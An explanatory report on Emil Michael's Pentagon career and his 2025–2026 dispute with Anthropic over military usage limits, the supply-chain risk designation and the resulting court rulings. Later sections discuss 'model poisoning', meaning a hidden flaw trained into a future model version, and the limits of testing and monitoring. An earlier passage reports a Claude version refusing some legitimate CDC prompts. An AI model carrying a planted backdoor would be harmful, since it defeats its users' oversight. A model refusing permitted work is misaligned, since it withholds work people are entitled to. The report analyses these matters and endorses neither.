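# Emil Michael and the Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies

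## From Uber to the Pentagon's top technology post, 2024 to August 2025

Emil Michael is an American technology executive who has been Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering since May 2025. The post requires Senate confirmation, and its holder acts as chief technology officer of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Since August 2025, Michael's office has included the unit that contracts with frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. These companies therefore settle with him what the US military may do with their products. A dispute with Anthropic over that question brought him wide public attention in early 2026.

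### Career before the Pentagon

Michael studied at Harvard, earned a law degree at Stanford and worked briefly at Goldman Sachs before joining Tellme Networks, a voice-recognition start-up, in 1999. He helped run it until Microsoft bought it in 2007 for roughly $800 million, according to Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*. He specialized in negotiating partnerships. In one deal, AT&T took a stake in Tellme, and Tellme committed to buying billions of phone minutes from AT&T.

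He first worked at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2011, as a White House fellow under President Obama and special assistant to Defense Secretary Robert Gates. According to Lazarus, he managed projects in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan and cut the bureaucracy involved in getting soldiers their equipment. In 2012 he was briefly chief operating officer of Klout, a social media analytics company.

Uber hired Michael in 2013 as its senior dealmaker, and he became the closest lieutenant of its chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Over four years he helped the company raise more than $10 billion, according to Torrence in *Pentagon turns to ex-Uber executive in Anthropic feud over AI*, or nearly $15 billion, according to Lazarus. He also oversaw Uber's expansion into China and then the sale of its Chinese business to its rival Didi Chuxing. Much of Uber's growth came in cities where its legal position was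 uncertain, so bargaining with governments was part of the business. While at Uber he joined the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on private-sector practice. When he arrived, he was its only member with start-up experience.

Two episodes from Michael's time at Uber continued to draw attention after he entered public office. In November 2014, BuzzFeed reported that he had suggested spending a million dollars on opposition researchers and journalists to look into the private lives of reporters covering Uber. Michael apologized for the remarks, and he denies ever going after a reporter. In 2017, former Attorney General Eric Holder investigated Uber's workplace culture and recommended removing Michael, who left that June. Torrence writes that the company ousted him, while Lazarus cites a Business Insider report that he resigned, but both connect his departure to Holder's investigation.

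Michael later ran DPCM Capital, a shell company that raised money on the stock market to merge with a private business. It merged with the quantum computing firm D-Wave. He also advised and invested in start-ups. In May 2024 one of these, the AI search company Perplexity, added him to its advisory board.

### Nomination and confirmation

Donald Trump announced Michael's selection on December 22, 2024. Torrence reports from election records that Michael had given $1 million to Trump's super PAC that year, though he had also given $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Trump formally nominated him on Inauguration Day, according to *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

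The Senate Armed Services Committee heard Michael and three other nominees on March 27, 2025. Michael told the senators that he would improve the Pentagon's relations with the technology industry, work with venture capitalists and develop emerging technologies. In its written *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*, the committee had first cited the law that created the post, which calls for someone with an "extensive technology, science, or engineering background" and experience of managing advanced technological programs, and asked what he understood the duties to be. His degrees are in government and law, so his claim to meet that standard rested on his years in technology companies.

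He drew on the same experience in his written answers. According to ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael Confirmed as DOD Under Secretary for Research & Engineering*, he said he would look for chances to bring in private-sector practices "to drive innovation at speed and with efficiency" and would consider reviewing how the research and engineering office was organized. He also backed APFIT, a program that gives smaller companies money to move a finished prototype into production, according to Defense Daily's *Nominee For DoD CTO Sees Room For Culture Change; Supports APFIT Program*.

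The Senate confirmed Michael on May 14, 2025, by 54 votes to 43, and he took the oath on May 20. Supporters welcomed a businessman in the job. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the large Pentagon contractor Palantir, told Torrence, "You want someone in the Pentagon who really understands technology."

### What the office controls

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has less authority than the title suggests. In his answers to the committee, as summarized by Defense Daily, Michael said that a chief technology officer in industry usually directs all of a company's engineers, while the Pentagon's has to advise many bodies that each run different systems. The Army, Navy and Air Force employ their own engineers and have their own budgets.

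By law, the Under Secretary is the principal adviser to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense on research and engineering. The Under Secretary also sets policy for that work and supervises it. All of these duties are subject to the Secretary's direction. Michael's official Department of War biography, *Emil Michael*, describes the remit as the department's whole "research, development, and prototyping enterprise". It includes direct oversight of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, and of the Missile Defense Agency. The Under Secretary can also steer money and attention by naming priorities. Michael later cut the Pentagon's list of priority technologies to six and wrote that the department must become an "AI-First" organization.

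The Pentagon's chief technology officer can sponsor a prototype weapon and argue for it, but someone else normally decides whether the military buys it in quantity. Until February 2018, a single under secretary handled both technology and acquisition. The Pentagon then split the job on instructions from Congress, and a separate Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment now oversees procurement and upkeep.

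AI became an exception because of how the Pentagon had organized it. Since 2022 the separate Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had been responsible for data and AI across the department. It had its own contracting powers and answered to the Deputy Secretary, so when Michael arrived in May 2025 he could advise on AI but did not run the office that bought it. In mid-August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This gave Michael direct authority over the Pentagon's main agreements with AI companies, which his predecessors had lacked. Such authority matters more for software than for aircraft, because a model that works in a prototype can go out to thousands of users without a production line.

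### The agreements of July 2025

The most important of those agreements were a month old. On July 14, 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, following one to OpenAI in June. Each was worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop prototype AI systems for military use, including "agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

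The $200 million was the most that the Pentagon could spend under an agreement without changing it. The Pentagon owed a company only the money it had formally committed, and it committed money in stages as it ordered work. According to its contract notice for OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million of the $200 million at signing. Reports that Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract therefore give the upper limit of the loss, and the actual sum depended on orders that the Pentagon might never have placed.

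The awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allows for prototypes and which are exempt from most ordinary federal procurement rules. The two sides can write many of their own terms. This makes it easier to sign up companies that have never sold to the military, but it also leaves more to negotiate, including the conditions under which the Pentagon may use the product.

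The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which then still reported to the Deputy Secretary, signed for the government. Michael had been at the Pentagon for less than two months. He inherited the four suppliers and their contract terms.

### Investments in AI companies

Michael also brought a large portfolio of technology investments to the post. In a letter of March 20, 2025 to the Pentagon's ethics lawyers, which the Office of Government Ethics (2025) has published, he listed interests in more than two dozen companies and said what he would do about each. The holdings closest to AI were these:

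| Holding | What Michael undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (AI search) | Resign his position, keep the stock, stay out of matters affecting it |
| Tools for Humanity (identity verification) | Resign his position, keep vested cryptocurrency tokens, stay out of matters affecting them |
| Cerebras Systems (AI chips) | Keep the interest, stay out of matters affecting it |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Sell within 90 days of confirmation, stay out of matters affecting them until then |

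The promise to stay out restates a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, which forbids an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the official's finances, unless the official first gets a waiver or qualifies for an exemption. A contract with a named company is a particular matter, but a department-wide technology strategy generally is not.

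The sales addressed the most obvious conflicts, since Alphabet owns Google and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Michael drew criticism for keeping his stock in Perplexity. Gizmodo reports that he held between $2 million and $10 million of it, based on his disclosure, which lists values in ranges. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026), which carried an investigation by the news site the Lever, argued that such investments may give him a financial incentive to steer contracts toward certain AI firms.

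The strength of that inference depends on whether Perplexity gains when Anthropic loses. The two compete for users, but Perplexity builds its search product partly on other companies' models, including Anthropic's. Gizmodo notes that Perplexity had no direct contract with the Pentagon, though it did have an agreement to offer its search engine to all federal agencies, so it had an interest in government business generally. Anthropic's exclusion might benefit Perplexity, but only indirectly, and the statute requires a direct and predictable effect. The critics are making a broader objection about appearances, which compliance with the statute does not answer.

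Gizmodo draws a second connection through Tools for Humanity, which makes an eye-scanning device that verifies a user is human. Sam Altman leads both that company and OpenAI, which was to take over the Pentagon work that Anthropic lost. Michael's undertaking covers Tools for Humanity. OpenAI is a separate company, and the tokens give him no share in it.

Michael's stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raises a harder question because xAI was one of the four suppliers of July 2025. His ethics letter does not name xAI, but it lists several venture capital funds for sale and does not give their holdings. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that he sold an xAI stake on January 9, 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million, and that the stake was worth $1 million at the start of his tenure. The headline figure of a $24 million gain is based on the top of that range. At the bottom, the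 gain would be about $4 million, or about four times the starting value.

The Pentagon says Michael followed the rules. He had no authority over the office that chose xAI in July 2025, which weakens any suggestion that he picked a company he partly owned. But he began overseeing that office in mid-August and kept his stake in xAI for nearly five more months. The law allowed this if he took no part in particular matters affecting xAI. Disclosure forms list what an official owns and sells, but they cannot show which decisions the official did not take part in.

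The other public record of the sales is a set of certificates of divestiture. These let officials postpone capital gains tax on assets they sell to satisfy ethics rules, if they reinvest in approved holdings such as Treasury bonds. The Office of Government Ethics lists five for Michael in 2025, four numbered 116 to 119 and a much later one numbered 297. The list does not name the assets, so it does not show which sale the last certificate covered.

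### Usage restrictions and "all lawful uses"

The terms Michael inherited included usage restrictions, which bar customers, even the government, from using an AI company's model in certain ways. Lazarus reports that Anthropic's contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon came to demand "all lawful uses" (also worded "any lawful use") instead, meaning that the law, not the supplier's policy, limits what the military may do with a model.

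Suppose an analyst wants a model to search location records that the Pentagon has bought from a data broker, many of them about people in the United States, and Pentagon lawyers conclude the search is legal. If the model's supplier forbids mass surveillance of Americans and the search falls under that ban, the analyst has to drop the search or ask the supplier for an exception. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the analyst can rely on the lawyers' conclusion and does not need the supplier's permission. If a statute prohibited the search, the analyst could not run it under either contract.

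So the two terms differ only over legal uses that the company opposes. With AI there may be many such uses, because legislators wrote much of the relevant law before anyone could search millions of records this easily. A company that keeps its restrictions can act on what it knows of its model's faults without waiting for Congress. But the military then has to plan around limits that no elected body set and that a private company may interpret differently in a crisis. An "all lawful uses" term removes those limits, but it leaves the Pentagon's own lawyers to judge doubtful cases, at least until a court or Congress steps in. Some other limits on military AI are Pentagon directives, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

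Michael told an interviewer, in a report carried by The Republic, that he had come to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to giving drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy. He said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" for that work.

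## Renegotiating the contracts and the break with Anthropic, August 2025 to March 2026

### The contract review

When Michael took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025, he read the terms that came with the models. "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," he later told Pirate Wires (2026). By his account, Anthropic's terms barred the military from even planning missile or bomb strikes with Claude, the company's AI model. He blamed Biden administration officials for signing them and set out to renegotiate with every supplier.

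The history only partly supports this blame. Defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, but the Pentagon signed its own agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, under Trump. Military users also had more freedom than the public. In January 2026, the policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought.

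In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. It would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance of Americans.

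Michael tested the weapons restriction by describing hypothetical attacks to Anthropic's negotiators. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night and only an AI-assisted laser can stop them. He told Pirate Wires that the negotiators agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. He said they answered that this might be an exception too, but that he should call them each time he needed one. Michael later repeated the claim in a court declaration, where he dated the exchange to a meeting on December 4, 2025.

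*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) made the story public on February 24, 2026. It reported that the answer had come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and had outraged Michael. Anthropic called Michael's version "patently false", while Michael said that 20 people in the room could confirm it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which described the scenario as a nuclear strike on the United States, called the two accounts "starkly different". Even by Michael's account, Anthropic was willing to allow some automated defense. He objected to having to ask, saying he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need.

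### The January direction and the Venezuela raid

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Michael had already been demanding this language in negotiations, but the written order meant he could no longer accept Anthropic's two exclusions unless Hegseth changed it.

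Days earlier, US forces had raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports, the forces used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a contractor whose military software includes it. Afterward someone at Anthropic contacted Palantir about Claude's role, and Palantir told the Pentagon.

Michael called this the "trigger point" in the talks. He told Pirate Wires that a senior Anthropic executive had been seeking classified information and had implied that the company might withdraw its software, or add a guardrail, if it disliked how the military used it. On the *All-In* podcast on March 6, he recalled asking what would happen if Claude went down or refused a request during the next such operation and left US personnel at risk. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told Hegseth about this concern, and that it was a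 "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who realized how much they depended on one supplier. At the time, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had cleared for classified work.

Anthropic called this account of the exchange false. A spokesperson said the company had raised no concerns with any industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's evidence did not show whether the executive had asked about Claude's performance, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop Claude's use in the operation. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to that use.

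The evidence for an implied threat is Michael's account of what Palantir told the Pentagon. His point about dependence holds whatever the executive meant, because the Pentagon had no second model ready for classified networks. The Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" months before the raid, so the raid cannot explain that demand. At most, it made Michael and Hegseth less willing to compromise.

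### What the emails contain

Amodei and Michael argued over the terms by email from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The emails became public on June 30, 2026, in a 346-page court document. In January, after several weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was hoping to hear Anthropic's "revised POV" (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). Amodei restated the two limits.

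On January 15 Amodei explained the limits in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Across the correspondence he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI had made things possible in surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could therefore resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, while resolving the one to surveillance would mostly require action by Congress.

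Michael replied that the proposal was "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles" before the two sides parted. When Amodei tried to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, Michael answered that the military makes no such distinction. The examples of attacks he had given Anthropic all involved defense, so he might have welcomed an exception for defensive weapons, but it would have left open who decides which weapons count as defensive.

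Michael was friendlier in public. At an Amazon Web Services event in Florida in mid-February, he said the Pentagon had signed the four contracts of 2025 "without a lot of specificity" and now wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on "the same baseline". Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* reports that he called Anthropic the only holdout but added, "We want all four of them."

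Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on February 15 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work. An official said that only one of the three had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work, but that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Late that night Amodei emailed Michael again, writing that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces part of the email.

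The two sides also looked for a technical solution to the weapons dispute. One idea was to run Claude only on cloud servers and never on the drone or missile. The Decoder reports that Anthropic judged this inadequate because a model in a distant data center can still make battlefield decisions. OpenAI accepted the same arrangement and presented it as a safeguard against autonomous weapons.

The talks collapsed over surveillance, according to the news site Parameter, when Pentagon officials demanded that Anthropic delete language preventing "analysis of bulk acquired data". That language would probably have stopped an analyst from using Claude on location records bought from a broker. If the report is right, the Pentagon was defending a specific, legal use of Claude as well as a principle about who sets policy.

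### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

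Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that he called Hegseth's threats "inherently contradictory", since Hegseth treated Anthropic as a danger to national security in one and Claude as essential to it in the other. Amodei gave a consistent account of the offer in private, emailing Michael the same day that the Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

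Michael replied on X the same day. PC Gamer quotes him calling Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". He also said Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military" and was willing to put the nation's safety at risk, according to Fortune (2026).

The emails give little support to the charge that Amodei was trying to run the military. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic did not suit its needs. He was also arguing his case in public. He called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism in a January essay, and gave *The New York Times* an interview on the same subject on February 12. Michael came to see the publicity as an "info op" meant to win over OpenAI's researchers and consumers who disliked Trump. Pentagon officials were also briefing reporters, some anonymously, and Amodei complained about it in the emails.

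Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google took its side in an open letter on the night of February 26, writing that the Pentagon was trying to get their employers to accept what Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called Michael the day before, and within a day the two had the outline of an agreement.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

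### Are company limits undemocratic?

Michael made his fullest public case against Anthropic's limits on military use to reporters in Washington on February 19. He said that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own policies is making a decision that belongs to elected government. "That is not democratic," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* reports that he also said he hoped Anthropic would succeed and would "cross the Rubicon" by accepting the military's terms.

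Amodei conceded part of this, saying that private companies could not go on deciding such questions in the long term and that Congress should set the limits, Fortune (2026) reports. But Congress moves slowly, and in the meantime he thought Anthropic should not sell Claude for uses it considered unsafe. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in every case, and he knew of no user who had run into the two limits.

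A contract restriction binds the Pentagon only if the Pentagon signs it. Officials who dislike a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, in which case no company has overruled Congress. Michael's argument had more force in early 2026 because he could not yet buy elsewhere for classified work. A Pentagon official told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly. The argument is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and find other suppliers, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining to sell.

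Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that a company insisting on its own rules would be a fair cause for dispute. She hoped Anthropic was instead asking how the military wanted to use an unpredictable technology, so that the company could help it do so safely. She thought many of the concerns would disappear if the two sides kept talking.

### What the law allows

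Michael also argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary. He said that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance", that the Pentagon has years of regulations on autonomy, and that it obeys both. Defense Daily's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Work With Anthropic Is ‘Under Review’* reports that he said the Pentagon did not intend to use AI for the two purposes that worried Anthropic.

No US statute, and no treaty the United States has joined, bans autonomous weapons as a class. Commanders must still follow the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The most specific rule in early 2026 was Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each strike.

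Under the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised systems that protect bases and ships from very fast or very large attacks are exempt from review, so Pentagon policy already allowed for Michael's drone-swarm scenario. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Surveillance law is stricter about intercepting messages than about buying data. The government generally needs a court order to wiretap people inside the United States. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant when police demand long-term location records from a phone company, but the Court has not ruled on records that the government buys. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data.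 The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it. Pentagon intelligence units have their own rules on handling information about Americans, but those rules count data that anyone can buy as publicly available.

Amodei was right when he wrote in the emails that US law permits some domestic surveillance. He worried that AI could assemble scattered purchases into "a picture of the attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens". Michael found this hypocritical, because AI companies also buy databases and scrape the internet. He told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon was not the FBI and that mass surveillance was "not our business", though the department does use commercial data to refine its AI systems and build intelligence profiles. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, made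 the opposite case in a court brief supporting Anthropic (ACLU and CDT, 2026). The brief described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

If the Pentagon had no such plans, Anthropic could fairly ask why it would not say so in the contract. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the company described its request as "narrow assurances". Michael's best answer was that neither side could define the forbidden uses precisely enough in advance, so officers would have to consult a company in doubtful cases. That is a real drawback, but it is a drafting problem, and the two men were still exchanging drafts after the deadline.

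### Could the supplier withdraw in mid-operation?

Michael's most practical argument was about reliability. In Florida he described an AI agent that suddenly stops working during an operation because of safeguards its maker built in, and called that "a risk I cannot take."

The evidence favored Anthropic on the technical question. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot enforce its usage policy by technical means. To replace a model, it must train a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving.

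A model can still refuse a request because of its training, even if nobody at the company intervenes. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the Pentagon was using a version built for national security, but the case shows that Michael's fear of refusals had some basis. Changing the contract would not remove these refusals. More testing and a second supplier would help, and Michael later sought what he called "redundancy".

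He extended the argument on *All-In*, saying that Anthropic's values might influence Claude's output, so Boeing could use it to build commercial jets but not fighters. Semafor quotes him as saying he did not "trust what the outputs may be". The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case then depended on whether it could trust the company. The district court rejected that case. In a parallel case in September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Hegseth had reasonably considered Claude a supply-chain risk, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

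### Talks after the break

Negotiations continued after Hegseth's announcement. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he had reviewed the latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, and said he was running out of time. The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that talks had resumed.

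Michael said something different in public that week. Fortune (2026) reported on March 6 that when Amodei described "productive conversations" with the Pentagon, Michael posted that no negotiation was active. Both statements could be true if the talks had stopped after March 4, but by then Michael had written that the Pentagon was close to a deal with a company that Hegseth had just declared a security risk.

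Anthropic sued on March 9. Hours later, Michael told Bloomberg News that he saw little chance of resuming negotiations. He called the lawsuit an "expected reaction" and said it would not change the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026). But on March 26, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had nearly reached a deal, and were pressing Amodei and the Pentagon to reopen the talks quietly.

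## Michael's memorandum and the court rulings on it, March to December 2026

### From announcement to designation

When Hegseth announced on February 27 that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon had not yet taken the formal steps the law requires. He also went beyond a designation by barring every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and he called the decision final.

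Michael's four-page memorandum is dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it on March 4. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) dates that order to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), while the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates it to March 5.

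Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that it received the determination itself only on March 19. It had sued the government ten days earlier.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar wording. Congress wrote section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) in 2010, out of concern that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk is broader:

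| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic could challenge it | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

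A company contesting an exclusion under section 4713 must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one in San Francisco.

### What Michael wrote

Michael argued that by restricting lawful uses of Claude, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the definition in section 3252. In his view, the contract dispute had become a security threat because the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose further when it claimed a role in approving operations. He explained in a later court declaration that the latter referred to the December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic told him to call for exceptions.

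Michael also cited Anthropic's publicity, writing that the company had begun acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". His last reason was the Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in the Venezuela raid. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. He also cited the company's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds.

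Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment for a section 3252 designation to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He told the court that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for supply-chain assessments of AI. His staff may well have known more about the technology, but the Under Secretary for Intelligence was not negotiating with the company.

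The memorandum's date is central to the charge that the Pentagon's security reasons were a pretext for a decision it had made on other grounds. Michael finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The government replied that an official may favor an outcome before the formal process begins, citing the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Biden v. Texas*. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, noted that the agency in *Biden v. Texas* had taken six weeks to reconsider.

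The memorandum's speed alone does not prove pretext, because Michael had argued with Anthropic for months and could have been writing down conclusions he already held. But Lin found no discussion of a supply-chain risk in the government's records from before the dispute became public, and the Pentagon had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Hegseth had also threatened the designation on February 24 as the consequence of refusing to allow "all lawful uses". If Anthropic had signed, it would still have trained Claude and could have changed the next version. The designation therefore looks more like a penalty for refusing than a response to a technical danger.

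### What Anthropic can change in Claude

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. He also described a risk of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Neither can happen with a model already in use. Its weights are fixed, so it does not change on its own, and Anthropic has no access to it. The Pentagon's version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The government offered no evidence against this account, which supports Anthropic's statement that it has no back door or "kill switch".

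The government then changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By summer, government lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train a flaw into a future version. They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

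Anthropic does have power over future versions of Claude because it chooses the training data and the behavior it rewards. It could make the next version refuse more military requests, with or without telling the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this power when it answered the "kill switch" argument. It wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon could keep a trusted old version, but that version would become outdated.

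The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with earlier results and human responses. Such tests would probably catch a model that openly refuses a whole category of work. They are less likely to catch a hidden flaw that appears only in rare conditions, because testers cannot try every prompt.

Any AI supplier could plant such a flaw, though, and the government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's software had found tampering. The case for excluding Anthropic in particular therefore depended on Michael's judgment that the company was less trustworthy than its rivals.

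### Judge Lin's rulings

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors and Trump's order to federal agencies. She delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and buy from other companies. The government appealed on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

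In her final ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, on August 27, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. In his memorandum, Michael had listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons the risk had grown, and Lin treated those passages as direct evidence of retaliation. She also cited the post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance".

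The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the contract term. This argument is hard to dismiss because Amodei made his refusal in a public statement. Lin rejected the argument because the restrictions had been in place for two years without any sign of lost trust. She added that government lawyers were now describing a risk that would exist whatever the contract allowed.

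She was also troubled by how far the government's position might reach. At a hearing she asked its lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

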